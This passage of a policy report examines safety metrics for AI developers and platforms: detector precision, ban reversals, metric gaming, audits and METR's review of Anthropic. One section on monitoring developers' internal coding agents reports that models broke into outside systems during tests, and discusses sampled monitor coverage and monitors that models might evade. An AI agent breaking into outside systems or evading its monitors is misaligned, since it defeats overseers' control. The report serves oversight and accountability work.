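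Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a month, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its detector flags 99% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The recall is 99% and the false-positive rate is 1%, but the precision is only 9%. Ten of every eleven alarms are false, because there are so many harmless conversations that 1% of them is far more than all the harmful ones put together. The general formula is:

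Precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 50%. At 1 in 1,000, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Precision therefore depends on how common harmful conversations are as well as on the detector, so a company whose users rarely do anything harmful will score worse on this measure.

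The error rate that eSafety requested from the companion companies is a poor substitute for these figures. In the example, the detector makes 10,000 mistakes in a million conversations, an error rate of 1%. A tool that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 0.1%. None of the four companies gave a percentage, but a percentage would have been of little use for rare harms.

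Low precision is manageable if the company checks each alarm again before acting on it, but does much more damage if the company bans users automatically. Checking with a second tool of the same accuracy would keep about 980 of the 990 harmful conversations and only about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, raising the precision to about 91%. This assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both will often wrongly flag the same dark short story.

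Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the tool missed. In the example, only 10 of the 989,020 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers who read a random 10,000 of them would probably find none. That result would give 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which allows for almost 300 missed conversations. The company could therefore say only that its recall was probably at least 77%, when it was actually 99%.

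Testers can get a more precise figure by feeding the detector conversations they know are harmful and counting how many it flags. This covers only the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

### Bans that a company reverses

AI developers rarely publish these error figures, but Anthropic voluntarily publishes how many users appeal bans and how many appeals succeed. This gives a rough idea of its false alarms. The table compares the figures in Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

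| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |
| Share of all bans reversed | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The share of mistaken bans in 2026 was probably higher than 0.4%, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed and some of the others may have opened a new account instead. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts, but that is probably too high because innocent users have more reason to appeal. A range of 0.4% to 11% is too wide to be much use to a regulator, and reviewing a random sample of bans would narrow it.

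The number of bans grew more than sixteenfold in a year, and most of the increase came in 2026, since Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The totals may not be comparable, though, because Anthropic described them in 2025 as bans for breaking its usage policy, and its 2026 description adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who used Claude in a country Anthropic doesn't serve but did nothing harmful with it.

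Anthropic also splits its child safety reports by how it found the material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against databases of known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Other companies could easily report the same split, which shows how much of a company's detection depends on material others have already identified. It doesn't show how much new material the classifier missed.

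### Safety staff

Staff numbers are comparable only if every company converts part-time work into full-time equivalents, which Character.AI apparently didn't. Breaking the total down, for example by language, can reveal gaps. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, point out that X's first report under the Digital Services Act listed over 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages.

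Staff numbers also need a denominator, and workload is a better one than the number of users. The detector in the example above raises 10,980 alarms a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 915 hours, or about six full-time moderators. A company with two moderators couldn't review them all, however good its detector was. Regulators could therefore ask for the number of reports and alarms per full-time reviewer. A company with good automated tools needs fewer people, so this figure is hard to interpret without the tools' error rates.

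### Monitoring a developer's own use of AI

Developers often use their strongest models internally before they release them. Some monitor this use with another model, which reads the record of what an agent did and flags suspicious behaviour.

An OpenAI employee's post from March 2026, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, reported that the company monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic came mostly from custom or local setups. Anthropic's coverage varies much more by type of traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about that report, Anthropic checked all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.02% of the least-monitored kind.

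OpenAI's 99.9% covers only coding, and Anthropic's 0.02% applies to whatever traffic didn't fit its other categories, so these figures don't show that OpenAI monitors its models better than Anthropic does. A regulator would have to define the categories before it could compare the two.

Sampling can also show that a model misbehaves often, but reliably catching a single dangerous act requires full monitoring. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, checking 0.02% of 10 million tasks would turn up about two cases. If it does something dangerous only once, the same check would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching it. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic said it had expanded its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents, which could mean 51% or 99%.

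Coverage also doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a model trying to evade it. In the comments on the OpenAI post, one reader noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported, but called this a low bar. Another worried that publishing the coverage figure could help future models evade monitoring. The employee replied that making monitoring an industry norm seemed more important. This argument is reasonable for an overall percentage, but a list of unmonitored setups should stay confidential.

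### Proposals for standard reports

Bommasani and colleagues have made the most developed proposal for what AI developers should publish regularly. They modelled it on social media transparency reports, which began in 2010 when Google published how many government requests it had received to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports.

The better social media reports put everything in one place, follow a predictable layout and explain the context. But companies choose what to include, their reports differ too much to compare, and they often don't explain how they calculated their figures. Bommasani and colleagues turned these strengths and weaknesses into six principles. Under these principles, outsiders draw up a single list of items for all developers, and developers explain their methods and disclose any omissions.

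Only a few of the 100 items on Bommasani and colleagues' list are operational metrics, including how often users break the developer's rules and how accurately the developer detects violations. They suggest sampling conversations to estimate the first. Most of the other items concern how the developer built and tested the model, so a developer could disclose most of the items without revealing much about how safely its service runs.

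The proposal still asked for much more than governments did. Of its 100 items, 57 appeared in none of the six government policies the researchers examined in early 2024, and the US executive order on AI at the time covered only five of them. The researchers deliberately left out the cost of reporting, which matters a great deal to a company with seven staff.

Bommasani and colleagues suggested that separate reports on harmful events could complement regular reports, as they do for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration had collected more than 27 million reports of side effects and medication errors by September 2023. Manufacturers must pass on any reports they receive from doctors and patients. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have since worked on adapting this system to AI. It also added seven items on monitoring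 after release, such as whether a developer discloses misuse incidents and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith.

Another approach is to let an outside evaluator see confidential information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. This approach suits internal monitoring, where the details are sensitive and the public couldn't check a percentage anyway. It works poorly for comparing complaint handling at dozens of chatbot companies, because each assessment takes so much expert work.

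### What developers publish without being forced to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 items. A developer gets a point for each item it discloses adequately, so the score measures openness, not safety. In December 2025, the 13 companies scored averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

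Developers disclosed their rules much more often than their results:

| Item or group of items | Result across the 13 companies |
|---|---|
| Which uses the developer permits and prohibits | All 13 disclosed this |
| Usage policy and its enforcement | 69% of points |
| Monitoring after release | 43% of points |
| Usage data | 25% of points |
| How well the model's safeguards work | 3 disclosed this (Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI) |
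| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | None disclosed this |

The last row shows the most serious problem for operational metrics, because most of them use usage figures as the denominator. Only Anthropic got full marks for its usage policy, which included publishing statistics on enforcement.

A high score doesn't mean that a developer knows how people misuse its models. IBM and Writer, which came first and second, sell mainly to other businesses and said they lacked information from those customers about how, and how much, people used the models. The index gives a point to a developer that says it lacks a figure and names the company that has it. A regulator could also accept that answer, then send its next notice to that company.

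Companies are also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The researchers scored six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information instead.

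### Do fixed metrics age too quickly?

Critics of a standard set can point to how much the index has changed. It used its original 100 items for only two editions. In 2025 the researchers kept nine of them unchanged, adapted others and wrote 55 new ones. Some old items did not cover developments such as AI agents, and others were too easy. For example, a developer could earn a point just by saying that its model was capable of "text generation".

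The revision made the index more useful but harder to compare over time. The average score fell from 58 to 41, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria also changed. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power it used in training, but the averages don't show how much came from the harder questions.

One reply to the objection is that some metrics become outdated much more slowly than others. Companies still report government requests to remove content, as Google did in 2010, and response times should stay useful for just as long. A metric tied to one technique, such as the share of prompts that pass through a list of banned words, could be obsolete in a year. It is therefore safer to define metrics by what a safeguard does than by the technique it uses.

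A regulator can also revise the list on a schedule and require both the old and the new figures for one reporting period. If the Index researchers had scored companies on both sets of items in 2025, readers could have separated the decline in openness from the effect of changing the test. Reporting twice would cost companies more, so this works only if the list is short.

Denominators are harder to keep useful, because the number of users means little once one customer can run thousands of agents. A regulator will probably have to add tasks or hours of work as denominators within a few years. Revising the list is still better than waiting for a permanent one, because companies can't recover response times they never logged.

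### Candidate metrics

Even a small company can afford most of the metrics below, because they come from a log it should be keeping anyway. Measuring prevalence and recall takes much more work, so a regulator could require them only from services with many users. The costs are rough estimates for a company about the size of Nomi.

| Metric | Definition | Denominator | Who could check it | Cost to a small company | Main weakness |
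|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | Reports received, confirmed and still open, by subject | Monthly users | Auditor with the report log | Low | Rises when reporting gets easier |
| Response time | Share of reports closed within an hour, a day and a week | All reports received, including open ones | Auditor with the report log | Low | Fast decisions may be wrong |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of conversations that are harmful | Random sample of all conversations | Outside reviewers who label the sample again | High | Privacy, and imprecise for rare harms |
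| Traffic coverage | Share of messages that a tool checked before the user saw a reply | All messages, including exempt ones | Auditor with system logs | Low | Counts weak and strong tools alike |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | Flagged conversations | Outside reviewers who label a sample of flags | Low to medium | Falls when harm is rare |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the tool flags | Harmless conversations | As for precision | Low once precision is known | Looks small even when most alarms are false |
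| Recall | Share of harmful conversations that the tool flags | Harmful conversations, estimated by sampling or planted by testers | Outside testers | High | Testers plant only the harms they think of |
| Reversed bans | Bans that the company overturned, by reason | Appeals, and all bans | Auditor with appeal records | Low | Many wrongly banned users never appeal |
| Safety staff | Full-time equivalents who review reports and alarms | Reports and alarms | Auditor with staff records | Low | Good tools reduce the need for staff |
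| Jailbreak fixes | Share fixed within a week and a month, after a new test | All known jailbreaks, including open ones | Outside testers | Medium | A paraphrase may still work |
| Internal monitoring | Share of the developer's own AI use that a monitor checked, by type | All internal AI use | Evaluator with internal access | Low if it uses few agents | Doesn't show what the monitor misses |
| Incidents | Events such as break-ins, with the number of records searched | Tasks in which the model could reach outside systems | Evaluator with the records | Medium | Companies that search less find fewer |

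## Metric gaming and how reported figures are checked

A company that has to publish figures about its own safety has a reason to make them look good. Metric gaming means improving a reported figure without improving the safety behind it. Companies can do this by lying, or by choosing definitions, ratios and reporting formats that produce a flattering number without stating anything false.

### Why figures with consequences get distorted

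The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, a rule now known as Goodhart's law. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, that this happens because people change their behaviour when they know others will judge them by the data they produce.

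Any figure also covers only part of a company's work. Suppose a chatbot company tells a regulator that it closed 95% of self-harm reports within 24 hours. Its moderators may have read every report carefully, or they may have neglected reports about child abuse to do so. They may also have closed the self-harm reports without reading them, or someone may have changed the times in the log. Bevan and Hood point out that a regulator who sees only the figure can't tell these situations apart.

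Gaming can spread even when most managers are honest. Some managers disclose their own failures, and others do their best and neither hide their failures nor draw attention to them. A third group shares the regulator's aims but bends the figures when it has a reason and an opportunity, and a few people set out to deceive. Honest managers may start bending figures too if they notice that rivals who do so get better ratings. Companies can also rank lower because they report a figure. WhatsApp came last in eSafety's ranking of response times partly because it had produced an estimate at all.

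### Narrowing the channel for complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required social networks that received more than 100 complaints about illegal content a year to publish a report on those complaints every six months. In the first full reports, for the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 265,000 complaints and YouTube 215,000, but Facebook reported 886, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019).

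Twitter and YouTube put the complaint form in the menu that users already opened to report a post. Facebook kept its form in the Help Center, away from the posts, so most people used the ordinary report button. Facebook left those reports out of its total, even when they concerned illegal posts.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report on user complaints. The office called the complaint form "too hidden" and said that a company with several reporting channels must explain them to users and count complaints from all of them. Facebook said it would appeal.

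A regulator that looked only at removal rates would not have noticed the problem at Facebook. Its 886 complaints covered 1,704 posts, and it deleted 362 of those posts, or 21%, which is between Twitter's 11% and YouTube's 27%.

Facebook's figures were no higher the next year. Its *NetzDG* (2019) report, from July, lists 674 complaints, although the fine came too late to affect that period. In 2020 the German government evaluated the law for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, and still found Facebook's form too hard to find and too complicated. By then, Twitter and YouTube were each receiving reports of more than 200,000 posts every half-year under the law.

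An AI developer could publish a misleading count of harm reports without meaning to. Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button beside each reply and a separate form for reporting abuse on a help page. Counting only the forms will give a tiny total, while counting every thumbs-down will mostly pick up complaints about wrong answers and bad jokes. A regulator should ask the company to list every way a person can report harm, then count the harm reports from each.

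### Choosing a flattering ratio

Social media companies like to publish the share of harmful content that they found "proactively", before any user reported it:

Proactive rate = removed items that the company's tools found first ÷ all removed items

The denominator includes only content that the company removed, so the rate leaves out everything that neither the tools nor the users caught. The same flaw affects YouTube's statement to eSafety that its own tools found 99% of the abuse material on the service.

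In 2021 Facebook reported that it had found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before users reported it. The same year a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents in which Facebook staff estimated that the company might act on as little as 3 to 5% of hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. If users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, of which its tools found 3,880 first, the first figure is 97% even though 96,000 posts stay up.

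A company can raise its proactive rate by making its service worse. In this example, users were first to report 120 of the removed posts. If the company hid the report button and users reported only 40, the rate would rise from 97% to 99%.

Facebook replied that the share of hate speech it removed was the wrong measure, because it also limits how many people see some posts without deleting them. It pointed to prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which had fallen to about 5 in every 10,000. That is a reasonable defence of Facebook, but it is also a reason not to publish the proactive rate. A developer that says its filters stopped 99% of the dangerous prompts it identified should have to publish, beside that claim, an estimate of the prompts it missed.

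### Redefining the event

For about a decade, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the human driver took over because the technology failed or because safety required it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Each company decided whether safety had required the driver to step in. If a cyclist swerved and the driver grabbed the wheel, engineers could later conclude that the car would have braked in time. Google replayed such moments in a simulator to identify those that might matter for safety, according to its first report. This is sensible engineering, but it means the count depended partly on the company's own software. Two companies whose drivers each took control 100 times could honestly report very different totals.

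The total also depended on where the company drove, because a car needs less help on an empty suburban road than in central San Francisco. And a company worried about its ranking had a reason to tell its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would have made testing more dangerous.

The reports also left out a growing share of the driving, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles required disengagement reports for testing but not for services running under a deployment permit, which companies need to operate commercially.

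The California DMV changed its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The California State Assembly (2026) called the change the most significant update since driverless testing began in 2018. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new safety metrics as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Companies must also report the miles their vehicles travel and more information about collisions. The DMV's proposal included notices that police officers issue when a driverless car breaks traffic law.

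These events are harder to exclude by changing a definition. Sensors record how hard a car braked, regardless of why engineers think it did, and a police officer has no stake in the company's ranking. The mileage provides the denominator missing from the federal crash reports. Companies can probably still game the figures, for example by programming a car to brake just below the threshold, but they would have to change how the car drives, not just how they describe it.

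If an AI developer counts only "successful jailbreaks with potential for serious harm", its staff must judge whether each attempt succeeded and whether it could cause serious harm. A regulator would get a more consistent count from an event that can be confirmed from logs, such as a reply that the developer's own filter flagged after the user had seen it.

### Meeting the target at the cost of the service

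From 2001, the British government rated every hospital and ambulance organisation in England from zero to three stars each year, mostly on whether it met a few key targets. Managers of zero-star organisations risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood collected evidence on the effects of this system.

Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some ambulance services had managed only 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, the worst managed nearly 70%. But inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. The number of responses normally declines gradually with each extra minute, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, which strongly implies that staff had recorded slower responses as within the limit.

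Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Some left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which kept those ambulances from other emergencies. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Another target required hospitals to find admitted patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

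In the worst case, one major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

The targets had some effect. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of those on the waiting list were waiting that long. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically checked.

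The eye hospital's mistake would be easy to repeat with misuse reports. If a regulator required chatbot companies to close 90% of reports within 24 hours, a report that had waited 25 hours could no longer help a company meet the target. Managers could improve the company's figure by moving moderators to new reports and leaving the old one, which might be the most difficult and serious. Requiring the company to publish its number of open reports would give it a reason to keep working on late cases.

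### Wrong answers

A company can also give the regulator a wrong answer. The best-known cases look more like carelessness than fraud, though outsiders have trouble telling the two apart.

X Corp's corrected answer about detecting child abuse in livestreams is one example. Ofcom has dealt with two others. In one of them, it fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for inaccurate data about its parental controls, Family Pairing. Ofcom had wanted the data for a report on how well platforms protect children, and had to leave out the details on TikTok's controls.

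In March 2025 Ofcom fined Fenix International, the company that runs OnlyFans, £1.05 million. OnlyFans estimated users' ages from a photo of their face and asked for further proof from anyone who looked younger than a set age. Fenix told Ofcom that this age was 23, but it was actually 20. Such tools are often wrong by a few years. If the tool took a 17-year-old for 21, that user would have had to show proof under the setting Fenix reported, but not under the one it used.

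In all three cases, the company told the regulator about a mistake that no official had caught. It is impossible to know how many other companies have found a similar error without reporting it, or have never checked for one.

### Audits

The simplest way to check these figures before publication is to send an auditor to the company to compare them with its records.

Hospitals in the English health service supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, mostly without audits. Bevan and Hood call the missing checks an "audit hole". They suggest a suspicious reader might conclude that ministers preferred not to check, since the figures also made the government look good. A regulator that has publicly praised a company's progress could be similarly reluctant to check its figures.

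In 2002 auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Honest mistakes were therefore far more common than cheating, so it would be worth auditing AI developers even when nobody suspects them of misreporting.

However, a figure can pass an audit and still be misleading. Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its content enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures fairly according to Meta's own criteria. If an auditor correctly confirmed that Meta's tools had caught 97% of the posts it removed, readers would still know nothing about the posts Meta missed.

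The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Companies choose their auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Financial audits have the same problem, but they work tolerably well because accounting rules leave firms fairly little freedom to invent definitions. Audits of safety figures will be weaker until regulators standardize the definitions.

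An auditor of a chatbot company could do useful work in a few days if the company kept a proper log. They could take a random sample of 200 reports, trace each one back to the original message, and check that the moderator's decision, the action on the account and the times all match. They could also plot every response time and look for a spike just below 24 hours. But an audit of the log can't find complaints that were never recorded in it, and most of Facebook's German complaints were never included in its NetzDG count.

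### Comparison with outside data

Outside data can reveal what a company's own records miss. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed by the health inspectorate said this had happened to them. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap was too large to ignore. eSafety already surveys children about chatbots and could ask them whether they have ever reported one and whether anyone replied.

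German journalists simply compared Facebook's 886 complaints with the hundreds of thousands its rivals reported. This method works only if several companies report the same metric, and it would have failed if they had all hidden their complaint forms.

A European Union database makes it possible to compare platforms' transparency reports with records of their individual moderation decisions. Since September 2023, the biggest platforms have had to send the European Commission a record of each decision, including the reason and whether they used automated tools. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most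 inconsistencies.

The database is partly to blame. Trujillo and colleagues found that its categories did not fully fit what platforms had to report. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that its format gave platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. A regulator designing a form for AI developers should expect the first year of data to be poor and publish the inconsistencies so that companies fix them.

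Even if the two sources had agreed, both could have been wrong, because the platforms wrote both. A comparison is stronger when one of the records comes from someone else. For example, NCMEC counts the reports it receives from each company, so a regulator can compare that count with the number OpenAI or Anthropic says it sent.

### Regulators' own tests

A regulator can also use the service as a customer would. Under Germany's NetzDG, a contractor for the Federal Office of Justice began filing complaints about various criminal offences through each social network's reporting channels in January 2019 and recorded how the company replied. *Überwachung der Beschwerdeverfahren sozialer Netzwerke nach §3 Netz-DG* (2021) reports on the third round, which covered the first half of 2020.

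The tests showed, as no company's published figures had, that people who used the special NetzDG form usually got a fuller explanation of the outcome than those who used the ordinary report button. So by steering users to the button, Facebook was probably giving them less information as well as lowering its count. But the testing was difficult. Only one firm had applied for the contract, and the government admitted in its evaluation that the methods were still changing from one round to the next.

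Test reports are a particularly good check on response times because the tester knows exactly when each report was filed. Suppose a chatbot company claims that it closes 90% of reports within a day. A regulator could file 50 reports from ordinary accounts and expect about 45 to be closed within a day. If only 30 were, chance would be an implausible explanation.

Testers can't lawfully create child abuse material to see how fast a company removes it. In a private chat, there is no existing content to report, so the tester must first provoke a harmful reply. A company that recognised the regulator's accounts could treat them better than everyone else's, so the regulator would need to vary the accounts, devices and subjects.

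### Penalties for false answers and reports from insiders

Penalties for false statements vary widely. Britain's Online Safety Act makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom false information, and a senior manager whom the company has named as responsible for its response to Ofcom can be prosecuted for failing to prevent the offence. California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false count of misuse reports would usually fall outside that ban.

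A penalty deters misreporting only if the company expects to be caught. TikTok and Fenix reported their own errors, and Ofcom fined them anyway. This was fair, because Ofcom had relied on the wrong data. But if companies expect a million-pound fine for reporting an error and no fine for staying silent, some will stay silent. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a scale of fines that are far lower for companies that correct an answer within, say, 30 days of discovering the error than for those that wait or get caught.

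Insiders are often the only people who know that a figure is misleading. Haugen's documents gave the public an estimate that no audit or test had produced. Nine English hospital organisations wrongly altered their waiting lists, and five of these cases came to light only after outside pressure.

California's SB 53 stops frontier developers from punishing staff who warn about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, but it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A moderator who knew that managers were closing self-harm reports unread would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Many moderators also work for contractors, often abroad, and may not know which figures their client reports to a regulator.

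The table matches each route with the check most likely to expose it at an AI developer.

| Route | How an AI developer might do it | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the channel | Count reports from a web form but not from the button beside each reply | Test reports through every channel |
| Flattering ratio | Publish the share of known attacks that its filters stopped | Outside reviewers who label a random sample of conversations |
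| Redefining the event | Log a jailbreak as "unexpected output" | Audit of the raw log against a fixed definition |
| Meeting the target at the cost of the service | Close reports unread just before the deadline | Plot of response times, and a second review of closed reports |
| Wrong answer | Describe a filter setting that engineers have since changed | Inspection of the live system, or an insider |

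### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can have excellent access to a company and still be unable to show the public why its conclusions are right. In the autumn of 2026, METR had this problem when it assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Checking figures on misuse reports or response times would raise the same question of who controls the evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI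 probably accounted for most of the speedup.

The agreement gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

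METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which is more than most auditors offer. Readers can see where the gaps are, but METR said they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The evidence it could discuss is fairly imprecise. Scores on a set of benchmarks rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

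METR also compared the public and confidential versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, its best estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers in the confidential version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one made Anthropic seem surer than it was that the speedup was below two.

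In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have reached this judgement from the public report alone.

METR depends on the companies it evaluates for information and access. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, although it ran a few tests of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The lack of payment removes one motive to please the company, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do further evaluations.

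Even so, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk. After reviewing a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR also acknowledged that its own methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Like eSafety, it would have trouble catching a complete but false answer.

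On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, requested the full, unredacted METR report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, called the redacted information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. That day Byrne (2026), under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

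Anthropic's reason for withholding the pages deserves some weight, because if they show how to speed up AI research, publishing them could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But as Byrne argued, that reason is much weaker against sharing a confidential copy. A committee could leak the material, but a government body with technical staff and secure systems could read it at less risk.

The bigger weakness is that Anthropic, the company under assessment, decided what to remove. Its choices may all have been justified, but no outsider can confirm that. eSafety handles this better, because companies that receive its notices propose what to withhold and eSafety decides. A regulator that hires outside evaluators to check operational metrics should also make that decision itself. It will rarely need to withhold much, since few of these figures are trade secrets.

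## Whether compelled measurement changes what companies do

Companies that answered eSafety's notices later reported faster responses and new safeguards, but it is unclear how much of this the notices caused. Economists have studied disclosure more rigorously in other industries. One disclosure law on drinking water apparently cut violations by a third or more, while a well-known finding about restaurants did not hold up when researchers checked it. AI developers meet some of the conditions under which disclosure seems to work, and large developers meet more of them than small ones.

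### Faster responses to reports

In 2022 eSafety asked Microsoft and its subsidiary Skype how long they took to deal with user reports of CSEA. It asked again for the second half of 2024 and published the old and new median times together in August 2025. Snap answered the same question twice under the periodic notices, and eSafety published the second answer in February 2026.

| Service | Earlier median | Later median |
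|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | 3 days (2022) | 1 hour 41 minutes (late 2024) |
| Skype | 3 days (2022) | 1 hour 49 minutes (late 2024) |
| Microsoft OneDrive | 1.5 days (2022) | 2 hours 32 minutes (late 2024) |
| Xbox | 24 hours (2022) | 1 hour 8 minutes (late 2024) |
| Snapchat | 1 hour 30 minutes (late 2024) | 11 minutes (first half of 2025) |

On these figures, Teams became more than 40 times as fast. But all four of the 2022 figures are suspiciously round, which suggests they were estimates or internal limits rather than medians from a log. If Microsoft's rule was to handle reports within three days and moderators usually handled them sooner, part of the reported drop in response time came from better measurement. That part would still be an effect of asking for the figures, but on the company's records rather than its speed. OneDrive's later median also comes from only 27 reports.

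Snap's improvement is more convincing. It gave both answers under the same periodic notice, and the time that CSEA material stayed available on Snapchat also fell, from 3 hours 21 minutes to 18 minutes. A change in how Snap timed its moderators wouldn't explain that second fall. eSafety's summary doesn't give a reason for either fall, so it is unclear whether Snap hired more moderators, reordered its queue or did something else.

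### Plans that companies put on record

A company that describes a plan in one periodic answer has to describe the result in a later one, so readers can follow several plans from announcement to outcome.

| Company | What it told eSafety | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It would check Outlook attachments sent worldwide for known abuse images, not just those sent from North America | Done by the first half of 2025 |
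| Microsoft | It would check files stored on OneDrive, not just shared ones | Done by the time of the second report |
| Discord | It joined the Internet Watch Foundation in 2023 to help it start blocking links to abuse material | Blocking began in the second half of 2025 |
| Google | It was developing checks for known abuse videos in Gmail and Chat | Checks began in the second half of 2025 |
| Apple | It would switch on nudity warnings by default for all under-18s, not just under-13s | Done by the second half of 2025 |
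| Apple | It was setting up a process to measure how long user reports took to resolve | No figure in eSafety's written summaries |

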